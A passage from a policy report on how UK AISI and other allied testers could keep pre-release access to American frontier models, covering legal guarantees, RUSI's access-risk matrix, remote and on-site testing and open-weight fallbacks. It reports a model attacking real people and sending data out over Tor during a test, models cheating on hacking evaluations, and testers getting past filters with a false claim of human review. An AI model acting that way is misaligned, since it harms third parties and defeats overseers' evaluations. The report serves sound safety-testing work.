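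The clause listing the grounds for suspension would be the hardest to agree on. No US president is likely to give up the power to act in an emergency, and a phrase like "unacceptable risk to national security" would cover almost anything, including the June order. The time limits may therefore protect access better than the list of grounds. An official who has to explain a suspension within two days and ask the president to renew it after 14 days is less likely to leave an ally cut off through neglect.

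Informal requests, such as a phone call from the White House to a developer, may also leave no record, so the guarantee should oblige the US government to tell its partner about them. Officials could still quietly break this promise, but an executive who could tell them that the president had promised Britain access would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was in September.

The promise would also have to come from someone senior enough to bind all the agencies involved. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine parts of the US government with some role in frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. A deal with CAISI, or even with the whole Commerce Department, would not have bound the National Cyber Director.

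The president could sign an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but a later president could drop it just as easily. A treaty would be firmer but would need approval from two-thirds of the senators present. Neither would give Britain a realistic way to sue. Woodward and Rogoyski call for remedies without specifying any, and the most practical one may be restoring access automatically when a suspension expires.

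A guarantee between governments would leave the companies free to refuse access, so Britain would also need either a commitment from each developer or a law of its own.

Trump's views on AI cooperation are unclear. In September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Less than three weeks later, his administration reportedly restored AISI's early access. He might accept a bilateral testing agreement more easily because it would not regulate anyone.

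### American law and published criteria

An act of Congress would be harder to undo than any of these arrangements, because only another act could repeal it. Congress could exempt allied governments' testers from export controls on AI models. It could also require officials who ask for a model to be withheld from those testers to do so in writing and report the request to the relevant committees. The White House could still make such requests, but hiding them from the committees would be illegal.

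The obvious place for an exemption is the remote access bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. If the bill becomes law unchanged, AISI will lose its best legal argument, that prompting a model is not an export. A short clause exempting allied testers would prevent this.

Congress could also address access in a general law on frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions two proposals from June: the Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and a federal blueprint from OpenAI. No such law appears to have passed yet.

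Five Democratic senators have asked the administration for some of the same protections without waiting for a law. In the August letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand published, they gave it 30 days to answer nine requests. Several of these would help allied testers if the administration agreed to them:

- Public standards for deciding when a model is too risky, with a way to tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous ability.
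- The names of the agencies and officials who make the decisions.
- A process in which companies receive notice, present technical evidence and appeal.
- A possible role for independent experts in setting the tests.

The administration does not seem to have publicly answered the letter from five senators, and it does not have to. The senators' main argument was about competition. They warned that customers who cannot predict when Washington will restrict a model may turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order.

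Published criteria would have made a modest difference in 2026. The Commerce Department could have written them broadly enough to justify the June order, but it would have had to explain why they did not apply to other models that could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. AISI could also have looked up in September how long the American review was supposed to last.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want developers to set up schemes that preserve access for certain users when a government cuts off everyone else. They suggest including allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and teams that respond to attacks. They do not mention testing institutes here, although someone has to check the repaired model before other users regain access.

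Congress may not always take the allies' side. CEPA describes a bill that has angered the Dutch and Japanese governments because it would extend American export restrictions on their chipmaking machines. A legislative package could easily include both a law that protected AISI and one that AISI's government opposed.

### Tying chips to certified regulation

A more ambitious idea would make access depend on how well a country regulates AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, to check whether each country has proper rules for frontier AI. Under a linked treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits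 what nuclear material can be exported to countries that lack inspections.

The scheme could help testers because Belfield thinks its rules should eventually require developers to let independent bodies such as AISI test a model before release, with access to the model and perhaps its weights. A country would keep its access to chips by meeting a known standard, which is less arbitrary than depending on whether Washington considers it a friend. A country that failed could reform and apply again.

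Members would build the system in stages, starting with a registry of advanced chips. Belfield thinks the registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits would follow, and then chips with built-in security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would refuse to sell to countries outside the system only in the last stage.

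Belfield accepts that the agreement would give excluded countries more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. It would also divide the world into countries that can have a powerful technology and those that cannot, a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might see it as another hostile act, although Belfield points out that China would at least gain a way to earn back the access it now lacks.

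The plan also fits 2026 less well than 2024. Belfield was building on American rules that required developers to report large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked those rules in January 2025. The United States now relies on a voluntary scheme, so it might fail the inspection it was supposed to impose on others. Britain has no law requiring tests either. If the agency applied the standard strictly, Britain could lose access to the chips AISI needs for its research.

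Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. They would also offer allied testers chips, which most can already buy. The disputes of 2026 were about models.

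## Can allies test a model that stays under American control?

Allies can run most of the tests that governments want before a release while the model stays under American control. AISI usually tests closed models by sending prompts to the company's servers, so the weights stay with the company. If American officials still worried about leaks, British testers could work at a secure American site, or CAISI could run AISI's tests and pass on the results. Both options would protect the model better, but AISI would depend more on what American officials let it see or take home. Using a secure site would not remove the need for a licence if Washington issued another order like the one in June.

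### RUSI's framework for secure access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches the kinds of access a tester might have with the risks of each. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after three online workshops and other consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The framework covers closed models and is meant for private testing firms and independent researchers. Government institutes face most of the same risks, but they also have their own secrets to protect from the developer.

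The framework has three levels of access. With "black-box" access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies. "Grey-box" access adds some inside information, such as the model's full written reasoning, or lets the tester retrain the model on chosen examples. A tester with "white-box" access can see everything, including the weights and training data.

Hurel and colleagues also list seven types of access:

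- sending prompts
- reading the model's internals
- changing its internals
- seeing its settings
- seeing training and evaluation data
- using connected tools
- reaching the computers it runs on

Hurel and colleagues' Access-Risk Matrix rates each type of access against eight threats, with separate rows for training data and evaluation data. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and a low rating means it contributes little. The ratings are expert judgments, which the researchers expect to revise as testers report more incidents.

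Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts could train an imitation on the model's answers. Access that allows changes to the model's internals is the riskiest overall.

### A test with the safeguards removed

Suppose AISI wants to know how well an unreleased American model, with its safeguards off, can break into a network. The developer could supply a version without safeguards and let AISI send it prompts, or it could let AISI remove the safeguards by retraining the model. The two options have quite different ratings in the matrix.

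| Threat | What could happen | AISI only sends prompts | AISI changes the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model or trains an imitation | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about its design to build a similar one | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a hidden flaw in it | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak | Someone learns how to get past its safeguards | High | High |
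| Weaponisation | Someone uses it in a real attack | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A tester leaks something by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Someone misuses an account left open after the test | Medium | High |

AISI should therefore ask the developer to make the unprotected version. The medium rating for theft in the last column also looks too low. Someone who can change the weights can usually read them, and the matrix rates the risk of theft from read access as high.

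The ratings depend on the type of access, not on how dangerous the model is. Credential compromise probably deserves a high rating for this test, because a stolen login would give a criminal skilled hacking help with no restrictions, while a stolen login to an ordinary chatbot is a nuisance. Jailbreaks matter less, since this version has no safeguards left to bypass.

Hurel and colleagues sort their recommended safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures. For this test, the developer could require hardware security keys, close accounts automatically when the test ends, and limit testers to the functions they need. AISI could screen its staff and promise to report any breach. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging and reviewing test sessions, but if the developer keeps those logs, it can see every question the testers ask.

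The framework mainly covers people who misuse access, and its researchers deliberately give less attention to models that misbehave on their own. This omission is a serious gap for hacking tests. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 targeted real people through internet-connected machines in AISI's research environment, so keeping the weights in America would not have prevented it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It has since promised live monitoring that can block a model's actions, and staff must now justify giving a model internet access.

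### The joint tests of 2024

Britain's AISI and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, jointly tested two American models in late 2024, before the companies released them. AISI published the results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

Each institute had its own access to o1 and ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For the hacking tests, each institute's software sent o1 a task and a list of tools. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on a sealed-off virtual computer before sending back the output. This continued until o1 solved the task or ran out of steps.

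Staff first tried a small set of tasks, reviewed what the model had done and fixed problems with the prompts. They then ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it all again. They needed these rounds because the early version of o1 often made mistakes when using tools. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.

o1 did better than the older models in the American institute's hacking tests, but not in the British institute's. The Americans used 40 public challenges and gave each model ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the level of a "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. On harder ones, both solved 46%. Both institutes' results could be right, because the tasks were different, but someone who saw only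 the American scores would have thought o1 was clearly the best hacker of the group.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it launched o1 on 5 December. On 18 December, they published their methods, scores and margins of error for tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They stressed that the results did not show whether o1 was safe to release.

They also published unflattering findings about Claude. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reports that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. With specialist software, the model matched and sometimes outperformed human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

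### Joint testing since then

AISI's website lists no joint report on an unreleased American model since o1, but the two institutes have continued to work together on safeguards. In 2025 both tested several versions of Anthropic's filters, some before launch. Testers got past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign the whole system instead of patching the flaw.

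The clearest recent example is the testing of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one shared set of results and compares Kimi K3 with American closed models tested without their safeguards. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

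The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on a single set of tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. An allied institute that tests an American model on someone else's computers could face the same limitation.

### Testing over a remote connection

Under this arrangement, which is close to what AISI already does, the company keeps the model on its own servers and opens accounts for named testers. AISI's software sends prompts and runs the model's commands on a practice network in Britain. When the test ends, the company closes the accounts.

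AISI can measure most of what it needs this way, including hacking ability, knowledge of dangerous biology and the strength of safeguards. Remote testers can also get much more access than ordinary users. Anthropic has given both institutes versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with details of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says OpenAI also supplied non-public tools and details of its safeguards. But AISI can study the model's internal activity only if the company builds a way to do it remotely.

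The main risks for the company are stolen logins, imitation models and leaked jailbreaks. AISI's main risk is that the company sees its test questions. Testers might have to leave out anything based on classified knowledge, and the questions could end up in the next model's training data.

AISI also has to trust the company to supply the right model. It can partly check this by repeating some tests on the public version after launch. If the results differ greatly, AISI could ask for an explanation, though the difference would not prove bad faith, since companies often keep improving a model until its release. The company also has to trust AISI's security.

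### Sending testers to a secure American site

The developer could instead put a copy of the model on computers with no outside connection at a secure site. AISI's staff would pass American vetting, travel to the site with their tests and run them there. American security staff would check their notes and results before anything left the building.

At an American-controlled site, British testers could in principle do everything they could do with the weights in London, including retraining the model and studying its internals. They could also ask it classified questions if the developer's staff could not see the machines. CAISI's agreements already allow American evaluators to test models in classified settings, so suitable sites probably exist, but there is no public record of British testers using one.

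Testing on site would pose considerable practical problems. AISI would have to rebuild its practice networks there, and one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to create. The repeated corrections in 2024 also suggest that testers would need to stay for weeks or return several times. The San Francisco office that AISI announced in 2024 might provide some of the staff.

The weights would be much harder to steal than if AISI held them in London, but British testers would still learn more about how the company built the model. AISI's secrets could leak too, because its hosts might copy its tests or learn which threats worry the British government.

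AISI would have to trust the American reviewers not to withhold findings just because they were embarrassing. A written list of what reviewers may remove, such as details of the model's design, would help. AISI should also be free to tell British ministers that reviewers had removed something, even if it could not say what.

### Letting CAISI run the tests

AISI could also send its tests to CAISI, which would run them on the model and return the results. The two institutes can share software fairly easily. In 2024 the American institute adapted its public hacking challenges to run on Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

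This works best for automated tests with clear right answers. It works poorly for safeguard testing, because a tester looking for a jailbreak decides what to try next by reading the model's last reply. Scores alone can also mislead, since a model may score low because it kept making mistakes with its tools, as o1 did, or score high because it cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI would therefore need full records of what the model did, and these could contain working attack code that Washington did not want to share.

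Very little about the model would leak to Britain, but AISI would have to hand over its private tests. It would also have to trust CAISI about which model it tested, how much computing time it allowed and whether it reported everything. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, whose department also decides whether to restrict a model.

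AISI could check some of CAISI's work by having both bodies run the same tests on a public model and comparing the results. This would catch technical mistakes, but CAISI could still leave out an awkward finding about the unreleased model.

Remote access is probably still the best arrangement for most of AISI's tests. A secure site would be worth the trouble for research that needs the weights. Having CAISI run the tests is a poor substitute for either, but it could give allies some early evidence during a 30-day American review. It might also suit institutes in countries such as Canada or Japan, which had little access to begin with.

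### Would these arrangements need a licence?

No export order on these models is in force now, but the Commerce Department could issue another at any time. The June order, as quoted by RUSI, covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside of the United States", so a British tester would have needed a licence even at a secure American government site.

Testing at the secure site may even be harder to defend legally than remote testing. A tester who only sends prompts can argue that nothing has been exported, but that argument is much harder to make for someone who examines a controlled model's weights or source code in person.

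If CAISI ran the tests, no foreign tester would use the model directly, so this arrangement is the least likely to need a licence. It could still raise questions if CAISI sent back working attack code, or if its staff entered prompts for a British tester who was following along. Greenberg Traurig warn that controls on foreign nationals can extend to indirect use of a model. Scores and written summaries should be much safer to share.

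Good security could still help an ally get permission. When Lutnick let some organisations back into Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk of the model reaching the wrong people. Axios reports that he had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. AISI could make a similar case with a secure site, a short list of vetted staff and accounts that expire. It would do better to agree these arrangements with BIS before another order, so that officials could exempt its testers by name on the first day.

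## What can allies do if access is refused?

An allied institute that loses early access to a model can test it once it goes on sale, study open-weight models, or work with a model built in its own country. Its government can also bargain to regain access. Only bargaining would let testers see what an unreleased American model can do, but the other options preserve more safety knowledge than might be expected.

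| Fallback | What testers can still learn | What they miss | Would it survive another order like June's? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing after public release | Whether the public version's safeguards hold | Flaws the developer could have fixed before launch, and often the model's full abilities | No, unless the order exempted testers |
| Open-weight models | What criminals can already download, and how models work inside | What the newest closed models can do | Yes |
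| A national or pooled model | How training shapes a model's behaviour | What the newest closed models can do | Yes |
| Bargaining | Potentially everything | Whatever the deal leaves out | Only if the deal covered formal orders |

### Testing after public release

Waiting until a model's launch hinders safeguard testing least, because testers want the product exactly as customers get it. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by the third day after its launch. AISI could do similar work through an ordinary account if the developer agreed to let it send dangerous prompts.

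It is harder to measure a model's abilities this way. AISI would first have to get past the safeguards itself, and a poor score might only mean that some safeguards were still working.

With the tests already built, AISI could get some results quickly, as it did when it ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. But attackers would have the model during that time too, and a fuller evaluation takes longer. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 12 weeks and Mythos 5.1 after about two months, so a month of testing that began at launch would take up a third to a half of a model's time as the newest version. Some models, such as Mythos 5.1, also never go on general sale.

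### How far behind are open-weight models?

Allies can keep testing open-weight models they have already downloaded, but the best closed models are more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases.

The July 2026 analysis covers two Chinese models. AISI gave them 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January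 and September 2025.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack. It fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. The estimate of four to seven months therefore fits the best open model better than open models in general. AISI trusts the network results less than the short-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

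Later estimates vary with what they measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and finds a gap of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer version of GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability and finds a smaller gap. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

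These figures compare public releases, so they understate what AISI would lose. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private for some time. An institute used to testing models weeks before launch would also lose those weeks.

Open weights allow research that closed models usually don't. AISI says some of its work on model transparency needs open weights. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model at any time. The tests are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

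### What the Kimi K3 tests found

UK AISI and CAISI relied on two tests in their July assessment of Kimi K3. One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on Chrome flaws. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Although Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

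The other test used the same simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. Kimi K3 got just over halfway on average, further than GLM-5.2, which got to step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten.

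Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the task, and a one-in-ten success rate would still be useful to a criminal who can keep trying. If that were the true rate and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The true rate could easily be much higher or lower, since the testers made only ten attempts.

The network was also an easy target, with no human defenders or security software and no penalty for the model if it set off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows those models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do.

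Attackers can download Kimi K3, so British defenders need to know what it can do, whether or not AISI has access to Claude or GPT. AISI could have run these tests without American permission once the weights were released.

### Why results may not carry over to closed models

Allies would take a risk if they estimated what a new closed model can do by testing an open one and adding a few months of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how such an estimate could go wrong. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every five months, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. AISI does not know whether these two models mark the start of a faster trend, or whether open models will make the same jump.

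An open model can also be close to the leaders in general ability but much further behind in a dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch, yet it could not complete any attack on the Chrome flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model struggles more with staying on track through a long attack and recovering from setbacks than with basic hacking knowledge.

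The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible, because a model trained on public closed models' answers would see few examples of the hacking work that those models' safeguards block.

Allies can learn even less about closed models' safeguards by testing an open model's. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer filter everyone's requests or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing. Claude and GPT rely heavily on filters and monitoring that testers can study only on the companies' own systems.

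Models can also behave very differently in the same test. Mythos 5 took nearly all the actions against real people and organisations in AISI's July incident. Without that model in the test, AISI might have thought the problem was minor.

Findings about safety methods are more likely to carry over from open models to closed ones, especially negative findings. If a technique for detecting deception fails on an open model, developers should hesitate to rely on it for a more capable closed one, but a technique that works still has to be tested on the closed model.

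### Will Washington press allies to avoid Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and US officials already warn other governments about them. The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* describes an April cable in which the State Department told American diplomats to warn about the risks of models distilled from American ones. The cable named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

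In August the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both its AI coalition and a rival one, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (The Indian Express). The draft was about joining China's new international AI organisation, not using Chinese models, and it is unclear whether the department sent it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports no general American ban on these models as of mid-October, but describes narrower measures such as procurement bans.

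US officials would probably object more to a British ministry running public services on Kimi than to AISI studying it. CAISI helped AISI test Kimi K3, and the United States benefits from knowing what Chinese models can do. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski worry that the United States could come to control allies' access to foreign open models as well as to its own closed ones. They advise governments to store the weights and own enough machines to run them, because the United States could cut off access to a hosting service as easily as to a closed model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, about 1% of the number in Isambard-AI.

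China could also cut off the supply. The Indian Express reports that in August Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. Neither government can take back copies allies already have, but either could make it harder to get the next model. Allies that want to avoid this risk can use Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It is about three months behind the best Chinese model, a gap that matters little for most research on how models work.

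### Could allies build their own model?

Four days after the June export order, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on American or Chinese models. According to Hansard, he said the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He said the team could use data from the BBC and the Met Office, and that the model would respect copyright. He declared an interest as a senior adviser to the institute.

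Tarassenko could be right about the price, but a model built for that amount would probably not replace Claude or GPT. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might therefore cost less than ten million in 2026. But the leading developers keep spending more, and on current trends a single training run for a large frontier model will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts.

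Britain is spending a fair amount on AI, but not on a rival to Claude. In the June debate the minister put the total at £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports another £140 million in the autumn Budget for Sovereign AI, the government's programme to back British AI companies, and calls the money modest by global standards. The News International's *UK launches £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence* describes a separate research lab with £40 million in funding over six years.

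Startups can also each get up to a million AI-chip hours of computing time through the Sovereign AI programme, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for about eight days, or roughly one-seventieth of the training compute that would have brought a closed model under the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

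Lumen Sovereign, from the London company Cosine, is the closest thing to a national model so far. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine plans to train the model entirely on Isambard-AI and have it ready by the end of 2026. Banks, defence companies and other customers would run it on their own machines for work such as checking for money laundering, reviewing legal documents and testing cybersecurity.

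AISI could learn things from a model like this that it cannot learn by downloading Kimi. If Cosine agreed, researchers could examine the training data, save copies of the model at each stage of training and see when an unwanted behaviour appeared. They could also ask for a change and compare the results, though none of this would show them what Mythos can do.

Allies could afford more AI chips by pooling their money. Woodward and Rogoyski describe European plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe plans seven of them, for about €30 billion. Europe would still import the chips, so pooling would reduce its dependence on American models more than on American hardware.

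Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot keep pace in training models but can control where and how models run. They estimate that domestic computers for running open-weight or licensed models would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that independent testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year. Britain already has much of this. A smaller ally might do best to hire testers first, since expertise is harder to rent than computers.

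Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for countries other than the United States and China, is more worried about the political effects of a national model. A project can report progress for years without ever catching up, and ministers who have funded it may push public bodies to use its model and put off negotiating for better ones. The danger for AISI is that ministers could treat a British model as a substitute for access to American ones.

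### What could allies bargain with?

Leicht thinks these countries should import the best AI and secure the supply through long-term "compute for access" deals. For example, a government would support data centres for an American developer in return for a guarantee that public bodies and businesses can use the developer's models.

These deals are meant to address three risks. If a supplier raises its prices, a country can switch to another, provided it has kept its systems compatible with other models. If a supplier diverts scarce computing power to other customers, having several suppliers helps. A complete cut-off is much harder to guard against. Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a weaker developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

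AISI needs relatively little computing power, so a cut-off threatens it more than high prices or shortages do. Leicht's deals offer the least protection against that risk. Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporting country's credibility for a long time. But the United States imposed one in June, and Britain and the EU were still seeking access to American models that autumn.

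A deal for ordinary use might not include unreleased models. The new biosecurity programme in the UK's autumn Budget comes with up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. That shows both companies want to work with the British government, but it could not use the credits for a model that the US government had blocked.

Allies have several things they could bargain with:

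- **Markets.** Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose restrictions. In June, however, the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's commercial interests within hours.
- **Chip technology.** In the June debate the minister said Britain wanted leverage through technologies "that no one else can live without". Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* describes state backing for Fractile, a chip company now worth over £5 billion. But Fractile is still developing its chips, and its investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.
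- **Data.** Britain could offer developers data from public bodies in return for access, instead of keeping it for a national model. There is no public evidence that any developer wants it badly enough to defy the White House.
- **Testing skill.** AISI finds flaws that developers want to fix and gives American officials a second opinion. Britain would gain little by threatening to stop, but it can point out what both would lose by shutting AISI out.

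Testing skill seems the best of these for Britain, because sharing it helps both sides. The Netherlands and Taiwan have much stronger positions in the chip industry, but threatening to withhold supplies would risk their own industries to win access for a few dozen testers.

### Did bargaining power work for Britain?

Britain failed to get an exemption in June but regained early access in October, with the same market and the same testing institute. In June it wanted an exception to a formal order when even Americans could not use the models. In the autumn it only wanted the White House to drop an informal request, which was a much smaller concession for Washington.

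Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit. There is no public sign that Britain threatened to withhold anything or made a concession in return, though it could have done so privately. The October success is therefore decent evidence that a valued partner can persuade Washington to drop a minor restriction, but not much evidence that allies can use chips, data or markets to force a change.

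Leicht also recommends that countries negotiate together. Britain seems to have won access only for itself, which leaves the other allied institutes with a weaker case unless they can offer something AISI does not. Japan or South Korea, for example, could test whether safeguards work as well in their languages as in English.

Narayan would not promise that Britain's access would last. While AISI has access, it could run the same tests on closed and open models and record which results match. If Washington or a developer shut it out again, it would know much better which findings from open models it could trust.
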